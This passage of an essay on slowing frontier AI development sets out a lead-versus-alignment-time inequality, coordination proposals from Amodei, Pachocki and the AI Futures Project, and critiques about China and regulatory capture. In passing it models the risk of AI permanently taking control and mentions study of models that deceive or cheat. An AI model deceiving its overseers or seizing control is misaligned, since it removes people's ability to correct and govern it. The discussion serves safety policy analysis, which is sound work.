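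In the second, the world economy speeds up over several decades as billions of AI agents take over more of the work, and nobody holds most of the power. People choose AI designs for what they can do and what they cost, and the most popular designs shape the future. A one-year delay makes little difference, but a design with a permanent 20% overhead could lose a large share of the market.

The third is a "Final Conflict" that lasts almost a decade, in which a few powerful factions fight mainly through propaganda, alliances and cold warfare. The faction with the cleverest AI advisers wins, even if those advisers are expensive. A safety method that stopped an AI from having a large influence on the world would be a serious handicap here, because leaders want advice that changes events. The same method might be acceptable in the slow economic takeover.

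M is therefore most useful in the first future, while the compute overhead and the performance gap are more informative in the other two. Kokotajlo also pointed out that competition on cost and performance may be most intense when nobody is in a hurry, because there is time for many designs to appear and for small differences to matter. He suggested hoping for something in between, with enough time to align AI but not so much that competition eliminates every human value that costs money.

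### Limits that apply to everyone

The inequality assumed that the rival spends no extra time on alignment. If the rival's own multiplier is R, the leader stays ahead when

M × T ≤ R × (T + L).

A leader with three years of development left and a six-month lead over its rival finishes in 4.5 years if its multiplier, M, is 1.5. It stays ahead if the rival's M is at least 1.29. If both have an M of 1.5, the rival takes 5.25 years, and the lead grows from six months to nine. Adding the same fixed wait to both leaves the lead at six months.

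Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that coordination would give companies time to work on alignment without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead, which is the main attraction of shared limits. He thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or cheating from such weak models. He argued that current models give researchers plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. If those capabilities were two years away, the delay would mean an M of 1.5 to 2, far more than a company with a lead of a few months could reach alone without falling behind.

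A limit that binds only American companies still helps, because a company then only has to stay ahead of its nearest rival outside the agreement. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest American competitor and nine months ahead of its closest foreign one, with three years of development to go. Without falling behind, it can accept an M of 1.08 if it acts alone, or 1.25 under a national rule.

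A national rule might also slow foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse American methods to steal. If each month of American delay also delayed Chinese companies by half a month, the nine-month lead would cover 18 months of delay, and M could be 1.5. Nobody has measured this effect, and the half-month figure is only an example.

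There are several proposals for the limit. Kaplan describes one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A company could stay within a limit based on pretraining loss alone while reinforcement learning made its models much more capable.

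Besides the nine-month lag, the AI Futures Project offers three options. The government could pause improvements altogether, set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or cap the risk that a company may take. To illustrate the cap, the group supposed that a race at full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, the cap would be roughly 1% per company per month, which the group called enormously high. In this invented example, a country protecting its lead stops slowing down when the lead runs out, even if the remaining risk is still 40%.

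Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Her version is closer to how we have defined the aligned project. The delay is also harder to predict than a fixed 60-day wait, because a company that can't meet the standard has to wait indefinitely.

### Objections to shared limits

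Getting rivals to agree may be difficult. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and that they might not reach a consensus. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused some training, while Anthropic said it had no need to. Amodei also warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

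Companies would need a way to check that their rivals were keeping to the agreement. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures would help show how fast a company was moving, but not whether its models were aligned, which would have to be established under a limit based on safety standards.

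Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's earlier essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he revised the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and Gould and Bostock estimate that the actual delay would be less than half of that. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of the extra year Amodei hoped for.

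Others worry about losing to China. Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He believes the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed.

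They disagree mainly about M, the extra time alignment needs. If M is a few months, the American lead may be long enough. If M is many years, it is longer than any plausible lead, and only an agreement that includes China can provide the time.

Another objection is that the leading companies would benefit from rules they helped to design. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. This could plausibly happen even if the companies mean well. In the earlier example of standing costs, an extra $3 million a year doubled the development time of a project with $10 million a year but barely affected one with $1 billion. A rule requiring every developer to pay for secure machines and outside audits could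 therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors. Exempting models below a certain capability level, as annawang suggests, would spare most small developers, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also warns of regulatory capture, but from the opposite direction. He considers rules that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and to stop development if it fails. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so he expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with official approval. The rule would add very little development time, and the low M would reflect a standard that failed to make anyone's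 system safer.
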